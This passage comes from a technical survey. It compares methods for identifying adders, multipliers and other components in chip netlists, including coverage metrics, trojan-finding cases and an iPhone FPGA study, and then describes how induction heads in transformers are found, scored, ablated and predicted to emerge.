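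Yin and colleagues also tested BoolE on the same two families of circuits from which they derived its rules. They collected the majority and parity patterns by running ABC on carry-save and Booth multipliers of 8 to 128 bits. The rules are valid in any circuit, so they can't create false adders, but BoolE may find fewer adders in designs that use other patterns.

BoolE did much better on the multipliers optimised with `dch`. Yin and colleagues ran RevSCA on them with and without BoolE, stopping any run after 72 hours. The times below include BoolE's rewriting.

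| Bits | Full adders in the design | Exact ones found with BoolE | Total time with BoolE | Total time without BoolE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 | 41 | 0.45 s | 0.04 s |
| 12 | 120 | 109 | 0.96 s | 0.30 s |
| 16 | 224 | 209 | 2.5 s | 17 s |
| 20 | 360 | 341 | 5.2 s | 25 min |
| 24 | 528 | 505 | 11 s | 9.0 h |
| 28 | 728 | 701 | 23 s | over 72 h |
| 32 | 960 | 929 | 44 s | over 72 h |
| 64 | 3,968 | 3,905 | 21 min | over 72 h |
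| 96 | 9,024 | 8,929 | 2.4 h | over 72 h |
| 128 | 16,128 | 16,001 | 9.2 h | over 72 h |

The paper's headline speed-up of more than four orders of magnitude excludes the time spent on rewriting. At 24 bits, verification time fell from nine hours to 0.07 seconds, but the whole process took 11 seconds, a 2,825-fold speed-up. BoolE made the whole process slower at 8 and 12 bits.

Without BoolE, the largest polynomial roughly doubled in size with each extra bit and reached 8.8 million terms at 24 bits. With BoolE, it had 629 terms at that width and 16,645 at 128 bits.

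BoolE missed exactly *n* − 1 full adders at every width *n*. This regularity suggests that the rules fail on the same part of the array each time. At 128 bits, BoolE recovered 99% of the full adders in exact form, compared with 21% after technology mapping, so its success depends heavily on which changes it has to undo.

### Matching a multiplier against complete designs

ReVEAL, a program by Chen and colleagues, compares the whole circuit with a library of complete multipliers instead of rebuilding the adders one by one. The library has 64 templates for each bit width, which combine different designs for the multiplier's three stages. AMulet verified all of them in advance, before any optimisation had hidden their structure.

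ReVEAL first has to choose a template. It can recognise Booth encoding from the signals that depend on exactly two of the circuit's inputs. In a simple multiplier, each of these signals is a partial product made by one AND gate, so more than two levels of logic behind them indicates Booth encoding. A graph neural network then predicts the accumulation and final-adder designs from small pieces of logic near the lowest and highest output bits.

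The predictions were always right for the partial products and accumulation. For the final adder, the top prediction was right 85% of the time, and the correct design was among the top three 98% of the time. ReVEAL passes its top three templates to several SAT-based equivalence checkers, which run in parallel until one reaches an answer.

Because every template is a correct multiplier, a wrong prediction can waste time but can't produce a false proof. Chen and colleagues tested this on a 64-bit multiplier with a Brent–Kung final adder:

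| Final adder in the template | Time to prove equivalence |
|---|---|
| Brent–Kung (correct) | 3.0 s |
| Ripple-carry | 3.4 s |
| Ladner–Fischer | 33 s |
| Kogge–Stone | 232 s |
| Carry-lookahead | 5,083 s |

The ripple-carry result also shows why proving equivalence doesn't identify a circuit's internal design. The proof took only slightly longer than with the correct template, although the two final adders have quite different structures. An analyst who accepted the first successful match would correctly label the circuit as a multiplier but might misidentify its final adder.

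ReVEAL solved 255 of 256 test cases, which were 64- and 128-bit multipliers optimised with `dc2` or `resyn3`. DynPhaseOrderOpt, the best of the three algebraic verifiers it was compared with, solved 191. ReVEAL's network was trained on multipliers of only 32 to 60 bits, so it generalised well to larger circuits. However, the training and test multipliers came from the same two generators. Each test also began with a complete multiplier whose inputs and outputs were already known, whereas an analyst working on a real chip would first have to find where the multiplier begins and ends.

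### Fitting a formula to the circuit

RTLREX, the language-model system that Tang and colleagues reported in November 2026, has no fixed set of multiplier designs. It treats the circuit as a function of its input words and tries to fit a formula to the outputs. For an output *w* bits wide, the basic form is:

*y* = (*c*₀ + *c*₁*t*₁ + *c*₂*t*₂ + …) mod 2ʷ

Each *t* is a term such as an input word, its square, or the product of two words, and each *c* is an integer the program must find. Suppose an 8-bit output depends on *A* and *B*. If both are 0 and the output is 5, then *c*₀ = 5. If *A* = 1 gives 8 and *A* = 2 gives 11, with *B* still at 0, the formula contains 3*A*. If changing *B* alone has no effect, but *A* = *B* = 1 gives 10 instead of the 8 expected from 5 + 3*A*, the difference of 2 suggests the term 2*AB*. The candidate is then 5 + 3*A* + 2*AB*, and the program tests it on further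 inputs.

For circuits with control bits, the tools fit a separate formula to each control setting. If no formula works, the language model processes the failed comparisons, requests more tests and revises the candidate. In `test27`, a contest circuit with 3,160 gates, automatic fitting found no formula that worked. The model generated a description with several conditional branches, but that description failed the equivalence check.

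The model's next tests used pairs of inputs whose sum was close to a power of two. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. The circuit was therefore storing the sum as a signed 10-bit number, which ranges from −512 to 511 and represents −512 with the same bits as an unsigned 512. The model had treated the sum as unsigned. Once the model corrected this, its description passed an exact check. The mistake did not affect sums up to 511, so tests on small numbers would have missed it.

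RTLREX solved all 30 circuits from the 2022 contest at ICCAD, a chip-design conference, while two earlier tools, Hybrid-DATE and WolFEx, reportedly solved 23 and 26. Tang and colleagues point out that WolFEx accepts a description if its checker runs out of time without finding a counterexample, which doesn't prove the description correct. RTLREX counts such a result as unknown.

Ordinary equivalence checking proved 15 of the 30 descriptions correct. Six needed algebraic proofs, and nine needed a combination of methods. The largest circuit has 91,584 gates and adds 13 products. RTLREX built an intermediate version of it that kept most of the original gates but replaced the final summation with plain adders. An ordinary checker proved the two circuits equivalent, and algebra proved that the intermediate circuit matched the formula.

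The contest circuits come with their inputs and outputs already grouped into words. RTLREX therefore starts with information that an analyst working on a chip would have to recover using methods such as those in *WordRev*.

### Finding a function that no part of the circuit computes

Rewriting can remove a whole operation from a circuit, not just a wire at its boundary. The main example in *Functional Matching of Logic Subgraphs* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a circuit that computes *a* × *b* + *a* × *c*. It gives the same result as *a* × (*b* + *c*), but no part of it computes *b* + *c*. With *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, the circuit adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and never computes 3 + 4 = 7.

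Structural and functional matching both fail here because each needs some part of the circuit to correspond to the component. The paper proposes a looser definition, under which a circuit contains a component if it is equivalent to another circuit that includes the component. In this example, that other circuit is *a* × (*b* + *c*).

The new definition needs a restriction, since otherwise a circuit could contain any component. Anyone could add an unrelated adder and ignore its output without changing what the circuit computes. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that circuits contain no logic that can be removed without changing their function.

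BoolE searches for such an equivalent circuit by applying rules, whereas Zheng and colleagues train neural networks to predict whether one exists. The networks turn the component and the circuit into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a classifier compares them. During training, the networks learn to give similar embeddings to circuits that have the same function but different gates. A second model predicts which gates belong to the smallest region that still contains the component under the new definition.

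The classifier was right on 94.5% of test pairs after resynthesis and 93.1% after technology mapping. Methods that relied on structure scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. The second model's predicted regions had an average Dice score of 91.3% on mapped netlists. This score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, and 100% means they are identical.

With these error rates, a search through a whole chip could return more false matches than correct ones. Half the pairs in the test set matched. After mapping, the classifier found 92.6% of the true matches and wrongly accepted about 6.4% of the other pairs. If only 10 of 1,000 candidate regions on a chip contained the component, the same rates would give about nine correct matches and 63 false ones.

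The negative examples were random circuits, which are probably easier to reject than near misses, such as a subtractor in place of an adder. So far the method handles only single-output circuits of moderate size, so it can't treat a full adder as one component.

### Guarantees and known functions

| Method | What it needs to know in advance | What a match guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cut enumeration | Truth tables of small functions | The cut computes the function, apart from any inversions the test ignores |
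| BoolE | Rewrite rules for majority and parity | An equivalent netlist contains an exact full adder |
| ReVEAL | Complete multiplier designs of the right width | The circuit multiplies correctly on every input |
| RTLREX | Input and output words, and types of formula to try | The description agrees with the circuit on every input |
| Learned subgraph matching | The component to look for, and training circuits | None |

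None of these methods can prove that a component is absent. BoolE missed 127 full adders in a 128-bit multiplier, and ReVEAL would find no match for a multiplier followed by an addition, because its library has no such design.

BoolE and ReVEAL depend most on a known list of functions. To find comparators, BoolE would need new rules, and ReVEAL would need new templates and probably a retrained network. Learned matching can accept a component that was not in its training data, but someone still has to supply that component.

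RTLREX's dependence is harder to judge, because its language model has already learned common functions. Tang and colleagues tested this by comparing RTLREX with the same language model without the specialised recovery tools. They used 100 truth tables from a 2026 contest, most of them for arithmetic operations. Both versions had the same general software, the same final checker and ten minutes per table. Without the recovery tools, the model produced 81 correct descriptions, 74 of which expressed the function in terms of words or numbers. RTLREX produced 100 correct descriptions, 80 of them at that higher level.

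The specialised tools therefore added only six high-level descriptions to the 74 that the model found without them. For the remaining 20 tables, RTLREX produced only bit-by-bit logic, which is exact for every input but doesn't show an analyst what the circuit is for.

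## Judging how much of a chip has been identified

Researchers usually report success as coverage, the share of a chip's gates that a tool has assigned to an identified component. Coverage is easy to compute, but it can be high even when the labels are wrong or unhelpful. It also barely drops when the tool misses a small component, even if that component is the one an analyst needs.

Identifying components is also only part of understanding a chip. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that involve hardware reverse engineering, distinguishes several results an analyst can reach, including a netlist divided into modules, modules matched to a library, and an account of the control logic. The most complete result is a reconstruction good enough for formal verification. Coverage figures mostly describe the matched modules.

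### Coverage in the 2014 experiments

Subramanyan and colleagues ran their program on eight netlists. The last column shows coverage after the program discarded overlapping components, so that each gate belonged to at most one component.

| Design | Gates | Coverage with overlaps | Coverage without overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip router | 896 | 65% | 64% |
| Voting machine | 1,360 | 53% | 45% |
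| Open8 processor | 1,807 | 70% | 62% |
| 8080 processor | 2,258 | 64% | 61% |
| ae18 processor | 3,466 | 69% | 65% |
| 16-bit MIPS-like processor | 6,986 | 94% | 93% |
| 8051 microcontroller | 8,164 | 79% | 76% |
| Floating-point unit | 14,291 | 78% | 73% |

The three largest designs score best because most of their gates are in the datapath, the part of a chip that stores, moves and calculates with multi-bit numbers. One library entry and one grouping rule can cover all 32 slices of a 32-bit multiplexer. In the MIPS-like processor, 49 components account for 93% of the gates.

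Control logic determines which operation happens when, and it has little of this repetition. A controller that opens a valve only in its third state and if two sensors agree needs logic that may occur nowhere else on the chip. No library would list that function, and there are no copies for the program to group. Such logic makes up a larger share of the gates in the smaller designs. Subramanyan and colleagues aimed at datapaths and didn't expect to reach 100%.

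Coverage also depends on which gates count towards the total. On the large system-on-chip, the program covered about 115,000 of the 168,730 combinational elements that remained after simplification, or 68%. That is 31% of the original 375,090. If the removed elements counted as understood, the figure would be 86%. The 68% is a sensible figure to report, but it isn't comparable with coverage of an unsimplified netlist.

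Six of this chip's seven cores had coverage between 62% and 70%. The video core reached 88%, largely because of one structure of more than 12,000 gates that reads the picture from memory. The other components cover only about a quarter of the core. Subramanyan and colleagues knew from the datasheet that the chip had a video controller and wrote an algorithm specifically to find this structure. An analyst can reasonably use such knowledge, but the 88% is a poor guide to how much of another video core the general library would cover.

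### Coverage and correctness

The program first reported 9,392 components in the 8051, including 5,447 decoders in a circuit of only 8,164 gates. Overlap resolution reduced the total by 96%, to 350 components, including 48 decoders, while lowering coverage by three percentage points.

Even 48 may not be the number of decoders a designer would recognise. In one of its searches, the program looks for outputs that depend on the same inputs. It accepts them as a decoder or a demultiplexer (which sends an input to one of several outputs) if each output can be 1 and no two are ever 1 together. Consider these two functions:

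*x* AND *y* AND *z*
(NOT *x*) AND (*y* OR *z*)

They meet both conditions, because one is 1 only when *x* = 1 and the other only when *x* = 0. But the second is 1 for three input combinations, whereas each line of an ordinary decoder is active for only one. The label "decoder" is therefore used more broadly here than usual.

The rule for choosing between overlapping components affects coverage too. On the router, coverage was 52.5% when the program had to keep or discard each component whole, and 64.3% from the same matches when it could keep some slices of a component.

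Maximising coverage also favours large components over small ones. Overlap resolution removed all 27 candidate counters in the MIPS-like processor and all but two of the 51 in the floating-point unit. Many of these candidates may have been false, but we can't tell from the coverage figure whether the program discarded any real counters.

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, use a stricter test. In their system, LOCA, language models rewrite a netlist piece by piece in a hardware description language. The finished description must be formally equivalent to the netlist, so that both give the same outputs in every clock cycle after a reset. A gate-by-gate copy would pass that test, so they also measure how much shorter the description is:

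*R* = 1 − (Boolean operators in the description ÷ Boolean operators in the netlist)

*R* is the percentage by which a description reduces the number of operators in the netlist. If the netlist has 200 operators and the description has 30, *R* is 85%. A copy of the netlist has *R* = 0. An attempt succeeds if the description is equivalent to the netlist and *R* is above 60%. LOCA succeeded at least once for 17 of 21 combinations of language model and design.

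Efe and colleagues tested whether a higher *R* made a circuit easier to understand by giving a language model 42 equivalent versions of one small design and asking it 19 questions about the circuit's behaviour. It answered 44% correctly when *R* was below 20%, and 82–87% when *R* was at least 40%. It scored 79% with the designer's own code. The test used only one model and one design, but it suggests that compression indicates how easy a circuit is to understand, which equivalence does not.

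The proof still depends on the netlist being right. Efe and colleagues simulated a disguised chip by giving its gate types false labels, such as calling every AND gate an OR gate. For a design of just 43 gates, 379 possible sets of gate functions remained after they ruled out others by simulation. LOCA can prove that a description is correct for an assumed set of functions, but this doesn't show that the chip uses that set. The method has also worked only on fairly small designs. The largest design its final version succeeded on had 4,909 gates, although an earlier version succeeded once on a circuit of 20,794.

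### Finding a trojan among the components

Subramanyan and colleagues also planted trojans in two of their designs. In the voting machine, a secret sequence of seven key presses lets an attacker choose a candidate, who then receives every later vote. Entering the sequence again turns this off. The trojan added 56 gates and nine storage elements.

After overlap resolution, the infected netlist had two more multiplexers and one more multi-bit register than the clean one. These additions were easy to notice because the clean design had only five multiplexers and one multi-bit register. Before overlap resolution, the program also reported 32 additional decoders, which came from the logic that recognises the key sequence.

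None of these components is suspicious on its own. The analyst would have to notice that a multiplexer chooses between the voter's button number and a stored value, and that the same button number feeds a group of decoders. The analyst would then have to work out by hand that the decoders belong to a state machine that controls the multiplexer.

After five XOR instructions in a row, the 8051's trojan sets every result on its way to the accumulator (the processor's main working register) to zero. It added only 25 gates, and coverage stayed at 76%. The program found one new counter, which counts the XOR instructions, and a gating function, which uses a control signal to set a whole word to zero. The analyst would have to identify the accumulator by following the outputs of the adder and subtractor, then trace the gating function back through some decoders to the counter. The analyst wouldn't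 need to know what the counter counts, because a count that permanently disables the accumulator is suspicious enough.

These cases show that the components can provide useful clues, but not how often an analyst would succeed. Subramanyan and colleagues knew where the trojans were and described the steps an analyst could take. They also compared each infected netlist with a clean one, which an analyst in their scenario wouldn't have. Even that comparison is somewhat noisy. After overlap resolution, the infected 8051 had one decoder and one memory fewer than the clean version, though the trojan had replaced neither.

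*HAL* gives an example that relies more on connections than on counts. Its tools recover the registers of an encryption circuit and draw the connections between them. Neither the key register nor the registers holding the unencrypted text should connect directly to the encrypted output, so such a connection suggests a trojan that leaks the key. An analyst still has to examine the gates along that connection by hand.

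### Test conditions and reproducibility

Karadağ and colleagues criticise the use of idealised inputs, such as error-free netlists, known module boundaries and a known input order. These inputs can hide serious failures. For instance, one misread wire in a carry chain could split a 32-bit adder into two shorter ones.

Karadağ and colleagues also criticise the choice of test circuits. Some researchers use unoptimised netlists, in which synthesis hasn't merged logic across module boundaries, and others use only arithmetic circuits. Testing a tool only on adders and multipliers can't reveal whether it would mistake a state machine for an adder or spend hours searching one. They recommend testing on complex designs with several kinds of optimisation and realistic errors added on purpose.

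Their review also examined whether others could repeat published results. Of the 187 papers, which cover chip imaging and FPGAs as well as netlist analysis, 31 reported publicly available code or data. Two shared the same material, leaving 30 sets to check. Five were no longer accessible, including those for the template method of Gascón and colleagues and the simulation graphs of Soeken and colleagues. All 20 available tools ran, though 14 needed adjustments first.

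Eighteen papers had working tools and results that the reviewers could test. The reviewers reproduced the key results of seven, which is 39% of those eighteen and 4% of all the papers. Most of the other attempts failed because the original netlists, images, labelled data or scoring programs were missing, so these failures don't show that the results were wrong. The 2014 coverage study isn't among the papers with public material, so its figures are hard to check.

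### The FPGA in the iPhone 7

In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) analysed a chip whose design they didn't know, a small FPGA in the iPhone 7 that Apple calls Maggie. Their study is one of the seven that Karadağ and colleagues reproduced, although the two papers share several authors.

The file that configures the chip comes unencrypted with the phone's firmware, so the netlist could be recovered without photographing any silicon. It still had 36 wires with a missing source or destination, which were repaired by hand later, once the surrounding circuitry was understood.

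Arithmetic was the easiest part to automate. The program found the FPGA's carry chains, which also gave the order of the bits, and added varying amounts of nearby logic to them to form candidates. It then checked each candidate against formulas such as *A* + *B* or *A* + *n*, where *n* is a constant, using an SMT solver, which is similar to a SAT solver but can reason about whole numbers.

| Part of the netlist | Gates | How the researchers identified it |
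|---|---|---|
| 35 arithmetic structures | 692 | Automatically |
| 118 registers | 1,342 | Automatically |
| 160 multiplexers | 1,217 | Automatically |
| Other datapath modules | 688 | By hand |
| Control logic | 631 | By hand |
| Not assigned | 926 | |

Klix and colleagues assigned 83% of the 5,496 gates to some structure. The automatic tools account for 59% of the gates, and the solver-checked arithmetic for only 13%. Some of the automatic work relied on manual results, because the register search did better when the researchers had already identified which registers belonged to the communication interfaces.

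Control logic remained the main obstacle. Many published methods assume that each state machine forms a small group of gates with feedback among them, but in Maggie one group linked by feedback contained more than 5,000 gates, most of the chip. The researchers looked for flip-flops that controlled multiplexers or registers and inspected the surrounding gates by hand, but often couldn't separate one state machine from another.

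They eventually worked around the problem by placing a small circuit board between the chip and the phone, recording the signals while the phone was running, and feeding them into a simulation of the netlist. The simulation showed which operations the chip performed at each moment. They used these to write a Python script whose outputs matched the recordings. A signal-processing expert then recognised the algorithm as a controller for the motor that makes the phone vibrate. The netlist analysis took months.

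The matching outputs are better evidence than the 83% that Klix and colleagues had understood the chip, although recordings can only test behaviour that occurred while the phone was being recorded. They had no source code to check the 83% against, so they repeated the process with improved tools on an open-source signal-processing design. The program assigned over 95% of the gates and classified all 17 carry chains as additions or subtractions. An expert who hadn't been told what the design was drew a diagram that largely matched the official one. The work took a few days, but the design was smaller than Maggie and did a similar kind of job.

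Results on other designs varied much more. Across six benchmarks, each synthesised for two FPGA families, the solver confirmed the function of 94% of the carry chains. The confirmed arithmetic made up only 32% of the combinational gates on average, and the share ranged from 1% to 91%. Processors were at the low end because they contain more control logic and fewer carry chains. Reporting only the 94% would make a processor seem far better understood than it was.

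### Signs of a failed identification

An analyst can check for four common failures:

- Missed components. A zero in the results may mean that a search didn't finish, as with the counters and shift registers on the whole system-on-chip. Separate searches of its cores found 13 shift registers and a counter. It also helps to compare the results with the datasheet and look for gaps in otherwise regular components.
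- False matches. Thousands of overlapping components of one type are a warning, as are labels that change when the overlap rule changes. The analyst should check the whole component against a reference, since its pieces can match individually without forming the component on the label.
- Wrong polarity. A memory that appears to store new data when it should hold the old may have an inverted control signal. Subramanyan and colleagues check this by finding which multiplexer input carries a stored bit's current value. If the multiplexer selects that input when the control signal is 0, then 1 means "write".
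- A function absent from the library. A large unidentified region with many repeated pieces probably contains a datapath component that the library lacks. Irregular leftovers are more likely to be control logic, for which adding library entries would help less.

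## Searching a transformer for induction heads

Searching for induction heads is the closest neural-network equivalent to looking up a component in a library. Researchers have a written description of the component, standard tests for it, and public models to run the tests on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

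A team at Anthropic including Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson first described induction heads in 2021, after working out how they operate in a two-layer transformer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned that description into tests and ran them on 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training).

### How two heads complete a pattern

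Suppose the text so far is A B C A, where each letter is a token. B came after A last time, so B is a reasonable guess for the next token. A single attention head can't make this prediction from the tokens alone. It computes its attention weights by comparing the current position with each earlier one, and the token B doesn't show that A came before it.

A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. It gives most of its weight to the position just before the current one and copies that token's identity forward, which leaves a mark at each position:

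| Position | Token | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | comes after A |
| 3 | C | comes after B |
| 4 | A | comes after C |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 4 the current token is A, so the head looks for a position marked "comes after A" and finds position 2. It copies B from there, which makes the model more likely to predict B. The same rule applies to any A and B, so it also works on sequences that never appeared in training.

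Each head does this with four matrices. The query matrix turns the numbers at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the numbers at each available position into a key. Multiplying the query by a key gives that position's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the four positions score 0, 5, 0 and 0, position 2 gets a weight of 0.98 and the others get about 0.007 each. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those positions. In an induction head, the query represents the current token, the keys represent the marks, and the value and output matrices copy the token itself.

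An induction head needs input from a head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer transformer should have none, and Olsson and colleagues found none in theirs. They also altered the design so that each key could include part of the previous position's key, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, as deeper models do.

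Induction heads can also be wired differently. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. In A B C A, the earlier head finds A at position 1, and the induction head attends to position 2 and copies B. A search for one wiring would miss the other, as with the two full adders that share a truth table.

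### Scoring what a head does

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and make that token more likely to be predicted next. In ordinary text, a head might attend to a word only because it often follows the current one, so the definition uses random tokens.

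The prefix-matching score measures the first behaviour. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a sequence of *s* random tokens followed by the same tokens again, without the last one. If *A*(*p*, *q*) is the weight that a head at position *p* gives to position *q*, the score is:

score = [*A*(*s*+1, 2) + *A*(*s*+2, 3) + … + *A*(2*s*−1, *s*)] ÷ (*s* − 1)

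For example, take the four tokens K, M, Q and T, so that the full sequence is K M Q T K M Q. A head might have these weights on the repeated part, with the ones that count in bold:

| Current token | K (1) | M (2) | Q (3) | T (4) | K (5) | M (6) | Q (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (5) | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | | |
| M (6) | 0.15 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | |
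| Q (7) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.70. A perfect previous-token head would score 0, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.17. The even head's score is that high only because the sequence is short. With 50 tokens instead of four, it would be about 0.014.

The copying score measures the second behaviour. A transformer gives every possible next token a number called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. According to the appendix of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the test converts a head's output directly into changes in the logits, skipping all later layers. It subtracts the average change and ignores tokens whose result is negative. It compares the increase for the attended token with the increase for all the tokens in the sample. The score runs from −1, when the head raises only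 the logits of other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the logit of the attended token.

Olsson and colleagues give both scores for three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When a text repeats the same sentence in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the foreign word that corresponds to the next one. Its low copying score may mean that later layers still have to process its output. The pattern-matching head can match "January bird" with "April fish", which has the same form (a month and an animal), rather than with "grey bird". It gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions in a range of similar problems. Both heads fit the definition of an induction head, but it describes only part of what they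 do.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much such a description leaves out. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Scherlis describes replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. A perfect previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the performance that the model lost without the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches of one token recovered only about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

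### Checking the weights

In small models, researchers can also look for the mechanism directly in the weight matrices. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices with the matrices that convert tokens to and from the model's internal vectors gives a table of how attending to each token changes every logit. If the head copies tokens, attending to a token should mainly raise that token's own logit.

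A common summary uses the table's eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) notes that an ideal induction head scores 1. But a score of 1 doesn't prove that a head copies every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens:

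```
                attend to A   attend to B
change in A         -1             2
change in B         -3             4
```

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is (1 + 2) ÷ (1 + 2) = 1, even though attending to A lowers A's own logit.

The other weight test checks for composition, meaning that one head uses another's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes the procedure for a head in the second layer or later:

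1. Measure how much each earlier head attends to the previous token.
2. For each earlier head, multiply its value and output matrices by the later head's query and key matrices. This gives a table of how strongly each current token attracts the later head to each possible mark.
3. Add these tables together, giving more weight to the heads that behave most like previous-token heads.
4. Add up the diagonal of the result, where the current token and the mark are the same.

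A large positive total means the later head attends more to positions whose previous token matches the current one. This measure agreed well with the prefix-matching scores in small models. However, it tests for only one of the two wirings, so it could miss a head that uses GPT-2's alternative. Olsson and colleagues found weights much harder to analyse in large models, where the blocks between attention layers change the heads' inputs, so they relied on the behavioural scores there.

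### Removing heads

None of these scores shows whether the model depends on a head. Ablation tests this by removing the head's output and measuring what changes. Full ablation replaces the output with zeros and lets all later computation change in response. Olsson and colleagues mainly used another version, in which they recorded every head's attention weights, then removed one head while keeping the others' weights fixed at their recorded values. This isolates what a head copies, but it hides most of a previous-token head's contribution to the circuit, which is to change where a later head attends.

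Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, by comparing its loss (prediction error) at the 50th and 500th tokens. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. Removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning by this measure, because the damage to ordinary predictions left more for context to improve. In a six-layer model, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the rest, and they could not explain why.

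They did not run ablations on their large models, partly because of the cost. Their main evidence there was that induction heads formed early in training, in the same narrow window in which the improvement between the two positions rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but called this evidence preliminary and indirect.

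Şahin and colleagues tested the suggestion by training a one-billion-parameter model in a way that rewarded copying less. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair in the same text, they left the error on the second token out of the training loss. This removed 31.7% of the training signal, and the model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Leaving out the errors at the same number of randomly chosen positions had almost no such effect in the first 5,000 training steps.

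They then gave both models 34 tasks whose answers usually couldn't be copied from the text, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing". The model trained to copy less averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples entirely, the model trained to copy less did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. They also found that the comparison between the 50th and 500th tokens mostly measures copying. Induction heads therefore probably matter less for this broader kind of learning than the 2022 results suggested, even though the tests had identified the heads correctly.

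### Predicting when induction heads form

An analyst who knows how a model was trained can estimate whether it should have induction heads yet. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per training update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). The heads appeared after about this many training tokens:

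*N* = *e*^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

*B* is the batch size and *C* is the context size. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. If the batch size doubles, the heads need 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

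When more of the training sequences contained repeated pairs of tokens, induction heads became stronger but did not form earlier. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, they did not form within a billion tokens of training.

The formula may not fit every training setup. The small models in the 2022 study read about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. For these models, the formula predicts the change at under 400 million tokens, but the change came after more than a billion. Their training sequences were four times as long as the longest Aoyama and colleagues used. Olsson and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the heads' formation.

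### Heads that take context into account

A simple induction head can fail to predict the next token when the current token has had different successors earlier in the text. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences with this problem. For example, a text might consist of the chunks *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a* in random order. In the second chunk, *a* follows *c*, but in the third, *b* follows *c*. A head that matches only the current token cannot distinguish these two cases.

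They also built sequences with another level, in which the order of the chunks followed its own patterns. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence. The researchers first used the standard test on repeated random tokens to find each model's induction heads, then checked which ones attended to the right successor. Some heads in later layers, which the researchers call adaptive, learned to do so over the course of the sequence, while static heads in earlier layers did not.

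The difference also appeared in ordinary English. One text mentioned San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, then the Alamo again, and ended with "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio", while a static head divided its attention about equally between the two cities.

The standard test doesn't distinguish adaptive heads from static ones, because each random token has only one successor. Similarly, if a test never changes a chip module's side inputs, it can identify one of the module's operations and miss the others.

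Saanum and colleagues traced the extra ability to other heads that gather information about the preceding tokens. A simple classifier using the output of several of these heads could determine with over 90% accuracy whether the current chunk was the same as the last. One of the heads attended to the previous token, as the basic mechanism requires. After the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the one from the right context. The previous-token head therefore provided more than basic information about previous tokens, which the induction head could apparently still get from elsewhere.

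### Several heads doing the same job

Models often have more than one induction head. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer model with 16 heads, including two previous-token heads and two induction heads. It also describes a way to find the induction circuit without looking at attention weights, by measuring how small changes to each head's weights affect the model's predictions for different kinds of tokens. Repeated pairs of tokens produce a distinctive pattern across the heads, and earlier work used this pattern to identify the induction circuit in four separately trained versions of the model.

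Having several heads with the same job makes ablation harder to interpret. Suppose three induction heads each add 5 to the logit of the correct token, and 1,000 other tokens have a logit of 0:

| Induction heads left | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.97% |
| 2 | 95.7% |
| 1 | 12.9% |
| 0 | 0.1% |

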